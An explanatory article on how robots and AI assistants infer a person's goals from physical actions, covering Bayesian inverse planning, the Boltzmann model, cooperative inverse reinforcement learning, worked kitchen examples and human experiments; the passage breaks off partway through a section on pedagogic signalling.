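# How AI agents infer human preferences from physical actions when language is unavailable

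## The problem and the terms it needs

Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence study how to infer a person's preferences from physical actions, as do psychologists who study how people understand one another. An assistant (a robot or software agent that helps with a task) watches what a person does with objects, infers what the person wants, and acts on that inference. Much of the research takes place in real or simulated kitchens because many recipes begin with the same steps.

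In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot took turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knew which one. Suppose they have brought onion, tomato, lettuce, cucumber and salt to the counter. The salad and the stew both use all five, so the robot cannot yet tell which of the two meals the person intends. Then the person puts kale in the pan instead of the bowl. The robot can now infer, without any speech, that the meal is probably the stew.

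An instruction in words would have been quicker, but people cannot always give one. An extractor fan can drown out speech, and a cook with both hands in dough cannot type. Some people cannot speak or find it difficult, and the person and the assistant may share no language. Ghose and colleagues also describe a cook who would have to interrupt another conversation to give instructions.

Some wishes are also hard to put into words. A request for oatmeal leaves open whether to use milk or water, which toppings to prepare and what to do first, and asking about each one makes work for the person. In *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026), people watched a short video of a robot carrying out a task and described what they thought its user had wanted. (VLA stands for vision-language-action, a type of model that turns images and instructions into robot movements.) They described the same physical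 aim in substantially different ways. So even someone who talks freely leaves part of a wish unstated, and the assistant has to infer the rest from their actions.

### The evidence in a person's actions

The simplest evidence of a person's goal is which object they pick up, but this evidence is weaker when more goals require that object. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a chef who sends a line cook for two raw eggs, which could be for a frittata or a soufflé. An observer who sees only the eggs should not assume the chef is making one dish rather than the other.

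The order of a person's actions is evidence of their goal when the task lets them vary it and different goals favour different orders. The kitchen game that Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) built for *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* had eight recipes and six ingredients. Players could fetch ingredients in any order, but every recipe required mixing before heating, so that sequence did not help the assistant identify the dish. Order also matters when a person physically corrects a robot. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier methods for treating each correction as an independent event. A person who lifts a robot's arm and then swings it sideways may be steering it round a laptop, but the lift alone suggests that they want the arm higher.

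An agent can also use the manner of a movement, including where the hand takes hold and the direction and speed of its first motion. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shaped blocks into holes. The participants could grab the arm at any time. A model used the point where a person gripped the arm and the velocity of the first movement to predict where the person would let go. It then used that prediction to infer the intended hole before the correction was over.

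How long someone pauses is also evidence of their goal, though weaker than their movements. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) describes a security guard watching someone approach a locked conference room. The guard may infer that a person who stops at the door for a long time wanted to get in, and that one who walks straight past was probably heading for the lounge beyond. In the paper's experiment, about 100 people solved Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. On one set of maps, their thinking time averaged 2.84 seconds when the goal was easy and 7.75 seconds when it was harder. When the same people guessed another player's goal, they relied mainly on the player's moves and secondarily on timing, which mattered most when the moves were uninformative.

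A person can also undo an earlier action. In Fern and colleagues' kitchen game, the player could put an ingredient back on the shelf, which is ambiguous because the dish may not need the ingredient or the player may have changed plans. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) used a building game in which each partner sees a private drawing of the finished structure from one side. Partners can place a piece, remove one or wait, and the robot revises its estimate of the person's drawing after both placements and removals. Only five people took part, and they could also talk to the robot, so the study cannot show how much a removal alone reveals about the person's drawing.

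Last, the person may push the assistant. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug too high above a table. A conventional controller treats a downward push as a disturbance. The arm gives way but returns to its old path when the person lets go, so the person has to push again. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective, and the robot changes how it does the rest of the task. But people push imprecisely. Someone who wants the mug lower may tilt it too, and a robot that learns from every aspect of the push will wrongly infer that the person wants the mug tilted.

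In *HINT-Blimp* (2026), five people directed a robotic blimp to one of eight places. When they used only pushes, nearly half of their successful attempts needed just one. If the first push was ambiguous, the person had to walk over to the blimp and correct it.

### Preference, goal and intention

Everyday speech and many papers use "preference", "goal" and "intention" loosely. A preference is a lasting ranking of options, such as a cook liking stew better than salad, and liking it with cheese. A goal is what the person wants from the current task, such as a vegetable stew tonight. An intention is a step or plan the person has settled on, such as fetching the eggs next. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish general preferences, which hold across situations, from goals, which form anew in each. Intention needs its own term because, as their egg example shows, an observer can be certain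 of the intention and still not know the goal.

Confusing a goal with a preference leads to mistakes. An assistant that sees a cook make stew once and records a preference for it will start on stew again tomorrow, when the cook may want something else. Most models also assume that the goal stays fixed during a task, and Ghose and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Real cooks do change goals partway through, for instance when they find that the onions have gone off. Baker and colleagues allowed for changing goals in one version of their model.

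Actions also differ in whether the person intends them to communicate a goal. Tipping kale into a pan reveals that the cook is making the stew, whether or not anyone is watching. A cook could also hold the kale over the pan for a moment so that the robot has time to notice. The two actions can look almost identical. The stranger at the locked door stops because of the lock, but *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), a dataset of hesitant movements that dancers taught to robots, starts from the observation that people often hesitate as a signal, to negotiate right of way or to communicate uncertainty. A deliberate push is a borderline case, because the person may want to teach the robot something or may only want its arm out of the way. Researchers call a person literal if they just do the task, and pedagogic if they choose actions partly to inform the assistant.

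### Reward, belief and planning under uncertainty

A reward function gives each situation and action a number, which is higher when the result suits the person better. Losey and colleagues write it as r = θ·φ − λ‖u‖². Here φ is a list of measurable features, such as the tilt of the mug and its height above the table, θ is the weight the person gives each feature, and the last term is a penalty for the person's effort u in pushing. The person knows θ but the robot does not. In the kitchen, θ can be just the name of the dish. The word "goal" refers to both kinds of θ.

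A belief is the set of probabilities that the assistant gives to the possible goals. It is called a prior before the assistant sees an action and a posterior afterwards. Ghose and colleagues use a prior in which all 30 meals are equally likely, which is convenient but not how people begin. Zhang and colleagues showed participants a puzzle with one goal that a player could reach and one that was impossible. Before any move, about 61% of the answers favoured the reachable goal.

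Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior. For each goal, the assistant multiplies the prior probability by the chance that a person with that goal would have done what it just saw, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose stew and salad are equally likely, and a person making stew would put the kale in the pan 90% of the time, but a person making salad would do so only 10% of the time. Seeing the kale go into the pan then raises the assistant's belief in stew from 50% to 90%. The hard part is estimating how likely a person with each goal is to take a given action. These estimates have to come from a human model, a formula or trained network that predicts what a person with a given goal will do.

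The assistant still needs a way to choose actions based on these probabilities. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions in which each action changes the world and earns some reward, while part of the world stays hidden from the decision-maker. In the kitchen, the assistant can see the ingredients but has to infer the intended dish from the person's actions. To plan well, it weighs what each action would achieve under its current belief against what it could learn from the person's next move.

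Fern and colleagues proved that exact planning of this sort is PSPACE-complete even if every action has a predictable effect. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems. However, their proof depends on rather contrived cases in which the person's actions, unlike an ordinary cook's, reveal almost nothing until it is too late to help.

### The assistance game

An assistance game models a person and an AI agent as two players who share a reward function that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game, and many papers still call it by that name or the abbreviation CIRL. The formal definition has eight parts.

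| Part | Symbol | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| World states | S | Where each ingredient is and whether the stove is on |
| The person's actions | Aᴴ | Fetch, pour, mix, put back, wait |
| The assistant's actions | Aᴿ | The same list or a different one, perhaps without pouring |
| Transition rule | T | How likely each next state is, given the present state and both players' actions |
| Possible goals | Θ | The 30 meals |
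| Shared reward | R | Points for the meal the person wants, less a small cost for each step |
| Starting probabilities | P₀ | How likely each meal and each arrangement of the shelves is at the outset |
| Discount factor | γ | A number from 0 to 1; below 1, a meal served sooner is worth more |

The kitchen's starting state and the meal are first chosen at random. Both the person and the assistant know the starting probabilities, but only the person sees which meal was chosen. At each step, both see the kitchen's current state, choose an action, and observe what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, but the assistant's strategy may depend only on the states and actions it has seen, so it cannot use the rewards to work out which meal is right.

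The shared reward addresses a flaw that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in the older method of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour. A robot that watches people in the morning could learn that they want coffee and, if it adopted their reward function as its own, would try to get coffee for itself. In the assistance game, the robot is rewarded when the person gets coffee. A second, less obvious flaw is that IRL usually assumes the person acts as if alone, whereas a person with a helper may benefit from giving up a little reward on one step to show the helper what they want.

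*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that in an assistance game, how the agent updates its belief about what a person wants depends on the person's entire way of choosing as well as on the action itself. If cooks making stew always reach for the kale first, then reaching for an onion first is evidence against stew, even though stew contains onion. If they have no such habit, reaching for the onion is little evidence either way.

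In theory, the game is easier than it looks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it reduces to a POMDP for a single planner, in which the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of goals. The best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about the goal. But the planner must write instructions for both players before the person learns the goal, and no designer can program the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption "clearly infeasible in reality". The reduction also requires that only the person has private information. In the building game of Mangalindan and colleagues, the robot has a private drawing too, so they had to use a more general and much harder model.

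### Where the idea came from

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They began by describing the set of reward functions that would make the behaviour optimal. In general there are many, so the behaviour alone is not enough to identify the right one.

Psychologists reached a similar idea while trying to explain how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that an observer assumes others act more or less rationally and works backwards from their actions to their goals. Their 2009 paper called this inverse planning and compared it with people's judgements about animated figures in simple mazes. The observer in these studies had to understand the figure but not help it.

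Fern and colleagues introduced assistance into the problem in 2007, when they described an assistant as a POMDP with the person's goal as the hidden state. They had in mind uses from organising office work to helping people with dementia. In the longer 2014 version, they called the model a hidden-goal Markov decision process and the person "the agent", which can confuse readers who expect that word to mean the machine. The possible goals might be all the dishes someone could want to cook. The person chooses actions by some rule, which need not be a good one.

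In that model, the person is part of the environment, like the stove. The 2016 paper instead modeled the person as a player who has a stake in what the assistant learns, and therefore a reason to teach it. Some later work did not adopt this change. For example, the coffee-carrying robot of Losey and colleagues still treats pushes as outside observations, and its model gives the person no reason to push more clearly than the task requires.

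## Working out a goal from what a person does

The simplest way for an assistant to infer a person's goal is to assume that the person is acting to achieve it, not to teach it to the assistant. The assistant then follows six steps.

1. List the goals the person might have.
2. Give each goal a prior probability.
3. Choose a human model.
4. When the person acts, use the model to calculate how likely that action was under each goal.
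5. Update the belief with Bayes' rule.
6. Treat the new belief as the prior, and return to step 4 when the person acts again.

The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty lies in listing the possible goals and choosing a model of how people act. Ho and Griffiths (2021) write in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that engineers often ask them for the latest model of human behaviour, in a form that fits easily into a control system, and they have to answer that no such model exists.

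### The human model

The simplest human model treats people as perfectly rational, always taking one of the best available actions. A designer can apply it to any new task by specifying what the person values. But Ho and Griffiths note that psychologists have documented people's departures from rationality since the 1970s. Because the model doesn't allow for mistakes, a single one can lead the agent to rule out the person's real goal.

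Many researchers use the Boltzmann model instead, in which better actions are more likely but never certain:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a, θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, θ))

The left side is the probability that a person with goal θ takes action a in situation s. Q is the value of the action, the total reward the person can expect from taking it and then carrying on towards the goal. The sum runs over every action a′ the person could have taken.

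The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes behaviour as uniformly random at β = 0 and optimal at infinite β. In between, an action worth one point more than another is e^β times as likely, which is about 2.7 times at β = 1 and 148 times at β = 5. Only the product of β and Q affects the result, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. For example, scoring meals out of ten instead of out of one has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

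Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the formula to a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed for choices between separate options. In Luce's rule, the chance of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. The Boltzmann model follows if desirability grows exponentially with reward. Information theory also justifies the formula, because of all the ways to behave whose average cost is close to the minimum, it describes the most random one and so adds the fewest further assumptions. Neither derivation is evidence that people choose like this.

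According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms assume that people act perfectly rationally, follow the Boltzmann model, or follow the closely related maximum causal entropy model. Designers can also learn a model of human behavior from data.

### Sandwich or soup

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a cooking task small enough to work through by hand. A person wants either a sandwich, which needs one portion of meat, two of bread and no tomato, or a soup, which needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomato. On each turn, the person and the robot each prepare one portion of an ingredient or do nothing. They earn a reward of 1 for the right meal and 0 otherwise. The robot starts out treating the two meals as equally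 likely.

Suppose the person is perfectly rational and plans as if alone. On the first turn, someone making a sandwich chooses meat or bread, each with probability 1/2. Someone making soup can usefully start with any of the three ingredients, so each has probability 1/3. If the person picks up bread, the robot multiplies each prior of 0.5 by these likelihoods and gets 0.25 for the sandwich and 0.167 for the soup. After rescaling, its belief in the sandwich is 0.60. If the person picks up a tomato, the robot is certain the goal is soup, because nobody making a sandwich would pick up a tomato.

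Choosing meat also raises the agent's belief that the person is making the sandwich to 0.60, although both meals need exactly one portion of meat. Someone making the sandwich has fewer other useful things to do, so they are more likely to choose meat than someone making the other meal. How strongly an action points to a goal therefore depends on what else the person could have done.

A belief of 0.60 is a weak basis for action. Malik and colleagues found that a robot that reasons this way sometimes fails to complete the right meal. They also solved the task for a person who chooses ingredients to signal the intended meal.

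Now suppose the person follows the Boltzmann model. To keep the arithmetic simple, a useful ingredient scores 1, a useless one scores 0, and doing nothing is not an option. At β = 1, a useful ingredient has a weight of e, or about 2.72, and a useless one has a weight of 1. Someone making a sandwich then picks up a tomato with probability 1 / (2.72 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.155. For someone making soup, the probability is still 0.333. After the person picks up a tomato, the probability that they are making soup is 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.155), or about 0.68.

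| β | Belief in sandwich after bread | Belief in soup after tomato |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Infinite (perfectly rational) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Raising β, which models a more reliable cook, makes the tomato much stronger evidence but hardly strengthens the evidence from the bread. The robot is unsure after the bread mainly because the recipes overlap, regardless of the cook's reliability.

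The order of a person's actions gives the robot information that the result alone does not. Suppose the robot waits for two turns while the person fetches bread and a tomato, which leaves the same food on the counter in either order. If the person is perfectly rational and fetches the tomato first, the robot can infer on the first turn that the goal is soup, and start on the second tomato one turn sooner than if the bread came first.

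At β = 1, the final belief in the soup depends on the order of the two choices. It is 0.68 if the person chooses bread and then a tomato, but 0.63 if they choose the tomato first. Once the bread is on the counter, a person making soup needs only meat and tomatoes, so they are more likely to choose a tomato than they were at the start, which makes the tomato stronger evidence for soup when it comes second.

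### Evidence that people infer goals this way

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this procedure. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, described as an alien, move through a maze towards one of three lettered goals. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the alien walked round the wall instead of through the gap, people rated a goal that the gap led to directly as less likely. As in the tomato example, they used an option the alien had not taken to infer its goal.

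The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of several models. Inverse planning had a correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings when it assumed that the alien keeps a single goal, and 0.97 when it allowed the goal to change. However, a simple rule that uses only the alien's latest move reached 0.96, because the two approaches predict similar ratings for most clips. They differed in clips where the latest moves fitted two goals equally well but the earlier route made one more likely. In some of these clips, people rated that goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the simple rule gave them about equal ratings.

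In a second experiment, another group of 16 saw the longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. The changing-goal model scored 0.95, the simple rule scored 0.91, and the single-goal model dropped to 0.57.

In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues extended the method to social goals. Twenty adults watched a large figure and a small one move around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small figure was heading for one of the objects. The large figure might want an object too, or might want to help or hinder the small one. When the small figure gains reward in the model, a helper also gains reward and a hinderer loses it. The researchers used 24 scenes, each stopped at four points, and set β to 2.

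The inverse planning model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.83 with people's judgements about the large figure, compared with 0.77 for a statistical model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance to each object. The cue model was slightly better at identifying the flower or the tree as the goal, but poor at telling helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.73 for inverse planning. It also transferred badly, with a correlation of only 0.42 on scenes with a movable boulder after being fitted to scenes without one.

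People's judgments sometimes differed from the inverse planning model's. In one scene, the large figure pushed the small one a single step towards a flower it had almost reached. People saw this as help, but the model did not count it as evidence of helping, because the small figure was so close that a helper could have saved itself the effort of pushing.

Both studies measure how well a model agrees with average human judgements, not whether it finds the right goal. The viewers also saw all the possible goals marked on a simple map. The results support inverse planning as a description of how people interpret simple movements, but they do not show how accurate it would be in a real kitchen.

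### Where the procedure goes wrong

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the goals on the list. If the cook wants tomatoes on toast and the list contains only the sandwich and the soup, a robot that assumes perfect rationality will be certain that the goal is soup as soon as it sees a tomato. A low fitted value of β can indicate that a goal is missing. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, the single-goal model fitted best at β = 0.5, because it could explain a detour only as noise. The models that allowed the goal to change or allowed stops along the way fitted best at 2.0 and 2.5.

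Setting β too high makes the assistant too confident in what it infers from a slip. Suppose a cook who wants a sandwich picks up a tomato by mistake, then fetches two slices of bread while the robot watches. At β = 5, the robot's belief that the cook wants soup jumps to 0.99 after the tomato and barely falls after the first slice. Its belief in the sandwich rises to 0.69 only after the second slice, which the soup does not need. By then, a robot that acted sooner might have added more tomatoes. With an infinite β, the calculation fails because the tomato rules out the sandwich and the second slice rules out the soup.

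*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supports this preference for a forgiving model with proofs that the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of error in its assumptions about how people choose, while the perfectly rational model is robust to none. But no standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. For example, an assistant that wrongly assumes a cook is happy to wait may conclude that the cook dislikes slow-cooked food, when the cook is only hungry.

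#### Counting the person's options

The Boltzmann formula also gives odd results when several options are nearly the same. Suppose a robot counts each slice in a ten-slice loaf as a separate option. A perfectly rational person then has 11 useful choices when making a sandwich and 12 when making soup. If the person picks up a slice, the robot's belief that they are making a sandwich rises only to 0.52, instead of the 0.60 it would reach if bread counted as one option, even though the cook and the recipes are the same.

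Bobu and colleagues found that this problem affects predictions about real people. They showed online participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A second group had the same left route but three similar routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, but 41% went left. Bobu and colleagues' alternative gives each route less weight the more similar routes there are. It predicted that the share would stay at 47.5%, which was statistically compatible with the choices of the 37 people in that group. The designer still has to decide which features make two actions similar.

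An assistant can also assume that a person has options they do not have. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) examines this error in simulations, including one in which a person steers around lava but can see only the area nearby. In the kitchen example, the tomatoes might be out of sight at the back of the fridge. A person making soup would then choose between meat and bread, just like a person making a sandwich. Picking up bread would be no evidence of which meal they were making, but a robot that assumed the person could see the tomatoes would still raise its estimated probability of a sandwich to 0.60.

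#### Goals that lead to the same actions

Even when the model is right, a person's actions sometimes cannot show which goal they have. Suppose a cook wants either a plain sandwich or the same sandwich with mustard, which goes on last. Every action before the mustard is equally likely under both goals, so however carefully the assistant watches those actions, its relative belief in the two goals stays the same as in its prior.

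The Boltzmann formula can also give the same probabilities for different sets of values. Adding the same amount to the value of every action leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every value while halving β. A person who cares strongly but chooses carelessly can therefore look the same as one who cares less but chooses carefully. This matters when an assistant has to weigh two people's wishes against each other, but not when it only has to find the best meal for one person.

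The person may not have a settled preference yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer a reward function from someone still learning how to obtain that reward. A cook trying an unfamiliar cuisine may choose a spice to find out whether they like it, but an agent using a standard human model would infer that they already do.

### Bad plans and unlisted goals

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random slips in single actions, but people also make poor plans and follow them faithfully. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches for a plan for a limited time, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. Because this person acts before the plan is complete, they can walk confidently into a dead end.

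The researchers inferred the goal with a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of weighted guesses instead of calculating every possibility. Each guess, or particle, combines a goal with a partial plan. When the person acts, the program extends the plans where necessary and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action. It can then drop guesses with low weight and add new ones.

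A test of the particle method used a maze where a figure needs keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. In one example, the figure sets off without a key it needs for the blue gem and has to go back. The Boltzmann method kept giving a high probability to the yellow gem after the figure turned round, because it treats mistakes as random slips, which make undoing an earlier move fairly likely. The particle method switched to the blue gem, as people did. Over ten such paths, the particle method's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann method.

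The particle method was also much faster. In the gem maze, it needed about three seconds of preparation, while the ordinary Boltzmann method needed about 55 minutes and still did no better than chance. A Boltzmann method that was given in advance the places the figure would visit was slightly more accurate than the particle method late in the path, choosing the right gem 80% of the time compared with 74%. So part of the particle method's advantage comes from needing less computation and not from a better account of people.

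This version still needed a list of goals. In many settings there are too many to list, and a cook may combine ingredients in ways no designer thought of. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by generating possible goals from what the person has already done. For instance, someone who has boiled a kettle may want tea, so an observer can consider tea without going through every drink and dish.

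They tested the idea with a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell an unknown English word. After each move, the program does the following:

1. It looks at the letters the player has just stacked and proposes words that would complete them.
2. It weights each new word by how common it is and how well it explains all the moves so far, and corrects for how readily the first step produces that word.
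3. It updates the weights of its earlier guesses in the light of the latest move.
4. It randomly selects a fixed number of guesses, favouring those with higher weights, and merges duplicates.

When the player puts "i" on top of "nk", "pink" is a natural guess. If the player then puts "t" on top of the "p" block, the letters "ink" still suggest "pink", but someone spelling that word would have no reason to cover the "p". The proposal step alone would keep the guess, but the weighting steps reduce its weight to almost zero.

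The researchers gave 100 people eight of 16 puzzles each. They compared people's guesses with those of the program, with a full calculation over every word the blocks could spell (145 to 807 words, depending on the puzzle), and with the proposal step alone. On a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, the program scored 0.35 when it kept only two guesses, the full calculation scored 0.31, and the proposals alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. The program's lead was small, and it fell short of the 0.44 that two groups of people scored when compared with each other. It was about as accurate as the full calculation while tracking far fewer words.

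The researchers excluded 139 of the 800 sets of responses because participants had added guesses without ever removing any. Excluding them may make people look better at discarding bad guesses than they are. People also held on to misleading early guesses, as the program did when it kept only two. Keeping more guesses tends to prevent this, and an assistant has no reason to copy this weakness. The assistant does need good statistics about which steps go together, because it can only consider dishes that its proposal step generates.

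### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

Sometimes an assistant arrives after the person has finished and sees only the result. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a room where people have been active already reflects what they want. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a door but forgets to mention a fragile vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

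Suppose someone who did not care about the vase would have a 10% chance of breaking it each day, and someone who cared would never break it. If the agent starts out treating the two cases as equally likely, finding the vase intact after one day raises the probability that the person cares from 0.5 to only 0.53. After 20 days, someone who did not care would have only a 12% chance of leaving it intact, so the probability that the person cares rises to 0.89.

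For each possible reward function, Shah and colleagues' method adds up the probabilities of all the action sequences that could have produced the room as the robot finds it. It then picks the reward function that makes this state most likely and combines it with the instructions the robot has received. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) interprets the state of the room more directly, as one choice from all the states it could have been in.

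Researchers tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the robot received no instructions but saw two apples in a basket near some trees, and it correctly inferred that it should pick more. Methods that only penalise changes to the room did nothing here. In another, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked having batteries, because it had little evidence to distinguish the two preferences. The ambiguity did no harm, because both preferences led the robot to put the remaining battery in the train.

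The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and broke it. But the robot avoided the vase when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then considered some routes that would have taken her through the vase.

The robot also has to assume how long the person has been active. It learns little if the time it assumes is too short. If the time is too long, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates the person's interest in tasks. For example, if Alice picked two apples in a few steps, she probably wanted them, but a robot that assumes she took 100 steps is likely to infer that she hardly wanted apples.

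These experiments gave the robot a complete account of how its world worked and a hand-written list of relevant features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models and moved to simulated robot bodies. The program could reproduce a specific skill after seeing a single state from someone performing it perfectly. Real rooms are harder because several people may have used them and some of what the robot finds may be accidental. Shah and colleagues also question whether a robot should act on tasks it infers this way, because it might do an inferred task instead of the one the person gave it.

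## When the person acts in order to be understood

Goal inference is simplest when the person just does the task. But if the assistant will do much of the remaining work, a wrong guess about the goal can lead to a much worse result, and the person may do better to choose a slightly worse action now that makes the goal clearer.

### A small loss for a clearer signal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved by example that expert behaviour can be the wrong way to teach an assistant. In the example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot doesn't know θ and starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

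Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more. An expert working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour would infer only that θ is below 0.5. It would act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on the first step and gains 4.1 on the second.

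Making two staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore better for every θ from 41/92 (about 0.446) up to 0.5, and by symmetry up to 51/92 (about 0.554). An expert working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that expects the person to signal should infer from one of each that θ is near 0.5.

The theorem states only that such games exist. If an expert's first action already identifies the goal, the person gains nothing by choosing another.

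Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a larger task, in which a person steers a robot around a grid for half of the time, and then the robot starts from a random place and acts alone. An expert steers straight to the most rewarding spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator gives up some reward to make the path more typical of the true reward function, and in one example visits both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after instructive demonstrations, even though it used an ordinary IRL method that assumed every demonstration came from an expert.

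The robot's assumption about how reliably the person acts also mattered, and an intermediate value worked best. A robot that assumes nearly random behaviour learns almost nothing from any path. But if it assumes perfect behaviour, many reward functions predict the same path, so the person cannot show the robot which one is right.

### Whether people do this

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) tested whether people change their behaviour when someone is learning from it. In one experiment, 58 people moved a circle across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, and the participants knew which were which. Half of them simply did the task. The researchers told the other half that a partner would watch their moves without seeing the points, then use what the partner learned on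 a new grid. The partner's points would count towards the participant's own bonus.

People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while people who were showing it to a partner stepped on more coloured tiles and a greater variety of colours, which let the partner see that those colours were safe. A model of someone planning around an observer's beliefs fit the demonstrators' moves much better than a model of someone who only wanted points. It did not fit significantly better for people who were only doing the task.

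Other participants then watched the recordings and judged which colours were safe. Their odds of being right were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing the task. Telling the watchers that the demonstration was meant to communicate also raised their odds, but only by a factor of about 1.14. So most of the benefit came from the demonstrator's choice of moves.

These results give an assistant good reason to expect signals, but the researchers had asked for the signals and paid for them. A cook with an assistant in the kitchen may be thinking about other things. Ho and colleagues' main model is also fairly modest, since the demonstrator plans around a literal observer and doesn't need to consider what the observer thinks about the demonstrator's intentions.

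### Two choices that depend on each other

An assistant that expects signals has a harder inference problem. Its interpretation of an action depends on how the person chooses, but a person who is signalling chooses actions according to how the assistant will interpret them. Following this reasoning naively would lead to an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, dealt with this circle in a simpler setting, where a teacher picks examples and a learner guesses the concept. They wrote one equation for each side:

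P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

Here h is the concept, d is the set of examples, and ∝ means the probabilities must be rescaled to add up to one. P(h) is the learner's prior, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. In the first equation, the teacher is more likely to pick examples that would lead the learner to the right concept. The second is Bayes' rule, applied by a learner who knows the teacher picks this way.

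A solution is a pair of rules that satisfies both equations. One way to find it is to start with a teacher who picks true examples at random, work out what a learner would infer, then what a teacher would pick for that learner, and repeat until the rules stop changing, which is called a fixed point.

A teacher can show a learner where a hidden rectangle is by marking two points inside it. At the model's fixed point, the teacher marks opposite corners and the learner draws the tightest rectangle around the marks. When 18 students played the teacher, 87% of the marks they placed inside the rectangle were in the corners, after correcting for the size of each region. Of the marks they placed outside it, 97% were close to its edge, as the model also predicted.

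### Solving for the person and the robot together

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) builds the same kind of fixed point into the assistance game. Shafto's teacher wants the learner to have the right belief, but the person in this game wants a meal and signals only when a better-informed robot would help with it.

On each turn, the robot commits to an action aᴿ. The person sees this action, because people can usually tell what a robot is about to do from how it starts to move, and then chooses an action aᴴ. The state of the kitchen is s, the robot's current belief is b, and the person's goal is θ. Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the total reward the team can expect from this pair of actions and everything that follows.

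**The person's choice.** The person follows the Boltzmann model:

P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

This looks like the formula for a literal person, except that the value now depends on b. An action can be valuable because it moves the food along or because it corrects the robot's belief, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

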